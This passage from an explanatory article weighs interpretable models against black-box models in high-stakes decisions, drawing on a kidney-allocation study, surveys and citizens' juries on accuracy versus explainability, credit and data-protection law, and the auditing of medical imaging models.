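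The researchers predicted whether someone would accept a kidney within the first 100 offers. They trained their models on 100,674 kidneys and tested them on 21,574 others, 65.5% of which were accepted that early. They set a penalty of 1 for leaving a hard-to-place kidney in the queue and 0.5 for skipping the queue needlessly. If p is the chance of early acceptance, the expected penalty is 1 − p for leaving the kidney in the queue and 0.5p for skipping the queue. The two are equal at p = 2/3, so a kidney should stay in the queue if its chance is at least that high.

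A decision tree and a set of 80 rules taken from a random forest both estimate this chance in a readable form. Each rule has a 99% confidence interval, calculated from kidneys held out from training. According to the tree, for example, kidneys with a very poor quality score and two particular signs of damage have a 3% to 7% chance of early acceptance. The tree or rule set recommends an action only if the whole interval is above or below two thirds.

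A procedure called the Arbitrator then combines the recommendations. It acts if both rule sets agree, or if one makes a recommendation and the other makes none. If neither does, or if they conflict, it defers the case. The researchers expect people to review deferred kidneys in practice, but in the study these went to a black box, XGBoost. The table compares the Arbitrator with using XGBoost for everything:

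| How the Arbitrator decided | Kidneys | XGBoost's accuracy | Arbitrator's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both rule sets agreed | 17,121 | 85.3% | 84.9% |
| Only the tree made a recommendation | 1,689 | 65.8% | 56.5% |
| Only the forest rules made one | 1,371 | 65.3% | 60.6% |
| Deferred to XGBoost | 1,393 | 70.4% | 70.4% |
| All kidneys | 21,574 | 81.5% | 80.2% |

The overall accuracy gap is 1.4 percentage points before rounding. Readable rules decided 93.5% of the cases, and they were almost as accurate as XGBoost where both rule sets agreed. The 14% of kidneys on which only one rule set made a recommendation account for roughly three quarters of the lost accuracy and about two thirds of the extra cost. If the Arbitrator had also deferred these kidneys to XGBoost, the rules would have decided 79% of cases and the gap would have been about 0.3 points.

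By the formula above, the Arbitrator would match an unreviewed XGBoost if people corrected about 7% of its errors without overturning any of its right answers. But a small gap can still matter. The test set included 2,738 discarded kidneys that weren't in the lowest quality range. XGBoost would have flagged 2,079 of them for faster placement and the Arbitrator 1,920. Using the more readable model would therefore have meant flagging 159 fewer kidneys, although nobody knows how many of those a surgeon would have transplanted.

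In return, people can question the rules. An AI agent compared 113 of them with published medical studies and suggested keeping 62, referring 43 to doctors and reversing eight. One of the eight skips the queue for kidneys with a good quality score but high creatinine, a sign of injury, when the records don't give lack of oxygen as the donor's cause of death. Recent studies suggest that such an injury need not shorten the life of a transplant, so doctors may have been turning down good kidneys. XGBoost learned from the same past decisions but has no short list of rules to check. The audit was exploratory, and doctors would have to confirm its suggestions.

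The study did not test human reviewers. It used XGBoost in their place, and specialists might do better or worse than its 70.4% on the deferred kidneys. The models also predict whether patients and doctors would have accepted a kidney in the past, not whether the transplant would succeed. The system is transparent, but it has too many rules to be simple. A single decision tree was 2.7 points less accurate than XGBoost.

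### What the public wants and the law requires

*Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports seven studies with 2,475 people in the United States and Britain. When asked about an AI that was assumed to be accurate, people rated the importance of being able to understand it at about 3.7 out of 5. They cared more when the stakes were high, and far more about parole than about sorting photographs. But when they had to trade understanding against accuracy, they leaned towards accuracy, and slightly more so when the stakes were high. The studies defined accuracy as making fewer mistakes, which may have made it sound more attractive.

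van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021), in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, gave people more time to think. Two British citizens' juries of 18 people each spent five days hearing experts and discussing four uses of AI. They then voted for one of three systems:

| System | Stroke | Kidney transplant | Recruitment | Criminal justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less accurate than experts, full explanation | 0 | 1 | 7 | 15 |
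| As accurate as experts, partial explanation | 5 | 2 | 20 | 13 |
| More accurate than experts, no explanation | 31 | 33 | 9 | 8 |

In the medical cases, jurors mostly wanted the right answer. One compared getting a kidney to winning a lottery: "When you win the lottery you just need to know that you won". In the job and criminal justice cases, jurors wanted people to be able to learn how to improve their prospects, and they worried more about biased data than they did in the medical cases. The choice of witnesses may have influenced these views. In the medical cases, jurors heard from a patient waiting for a kidney and a support worker for stroke patients. In the job and criminal justice cases, they heard from people who would use the system, but not from job applicants or defendants.

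The juries had to assume that explainable models would be less accurate. For predicting reoffending, where jurors most wanted an explanation, simple models have so far been about as accurate as complex ones, so courts may not have to choose between accuracy and an explanation. This trade-off is more likely for medical images, where the jurors' votes suggest that many people would accept a black box.

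People's answers in newer surveys also depend on how researchers ask the question. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* describes a survey by Haggenmüller and colleagues in which dermatology patients compared whole systems with several features. Explainability counted for 26.6% of their preferences and diagnostic accuracy for 20.6%. Such weights depend partly on the options offered, because accuracy matters less to the choice if all the systems are fairly accurate. In *Position* (2026), 86.6% of participants could imagine preferring an AI that reasons like a human if it was as accurate as the others, though most also considered accuracy essential. *People can change, and patterns can be broken* (2026) asked people to choose between accuracy and fairness. Between 68% and 80% chose accuracy in scenarios about prison, mortgages, insurance and jobs, even though the options they chose had moderate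 or strong bias.

Lenders in the United States have less freedom in choosing a model than these surveys might suggest, because the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires them to give specific reasons when they refuse someone a loan. A transparent model makes this easier, though the law doesn't require one. A lender using a points score can list the items on which the applicant lost the most points, whereas one using a black box has to work out the reasons afterwards and may get them wrong.

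The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to purely automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects. An introductory note to the regulation mentions a right to an explanation, but van der Veer and colleagues point out that such notes aren't binding and that lawmakers removed this right from the binding text. Rudin says it's unclear whether an explanation would have to be accurate or complete.

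### Images and text

For X-rays, photographs and written notes, a hospital usually can't replace a neural network with a page of rules. *Machine Learning for Medicine Must Be Interpretable, Shareable, Reproducible and Accountable* (Bektaş and Gönen, 2025) argues that all medical models should be readable by design, but concedes that scores doctors can work out by hand may be too inaccurate on complex data. It suggests networks that compare a new case with typical past ones. The explanations built into such networks can also be wrong, as the bird classifiers showed.

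People can still check the outputs of a network they can't interpret. Rudin describes one that had learned to use the word "portable" on X-rays, which referred to the type of machine and had nothing to do with what the X-ray showed. Overall accuracy could hide this problem. Testing the network only on portable X-rays would make it easier to find, because a word on every image can't help distinguish sick patients from healthy ones. Calibration also needs to be checked separately for each hospital, machine and large patient group.

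Such audits need patients' outcomes, and a clinic that sees 20 scans a week with scores near 80% would take seven weeks to collect the 137 results needed to detect a ten-point gap. If only patients with high scores have a biopsy, the clinic never learns how many illnesses the model misses, so it also has to follow up a random sample of patients with low scores. It can send the results to the doctors who read the scans, so that they learn which scores to act on, as people did in the experiments with coloured dots.

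Limits on use can prevent some of the remaining errors. London would approve a model only for the tasks on which it has passed tests, much as regulators approve a drug for particular illnesses. A network tested for ranking urgent scans would then need further testing before it could decide which patients go home. A hospital could also send borderline cases to a person, as in the kidney study. This requires a reliable estimate of the uncertainty in each prediction. Pollack and colleagues calculated such estimates for their readable rules but left complex models, such as XGBoost and language models, to future work.
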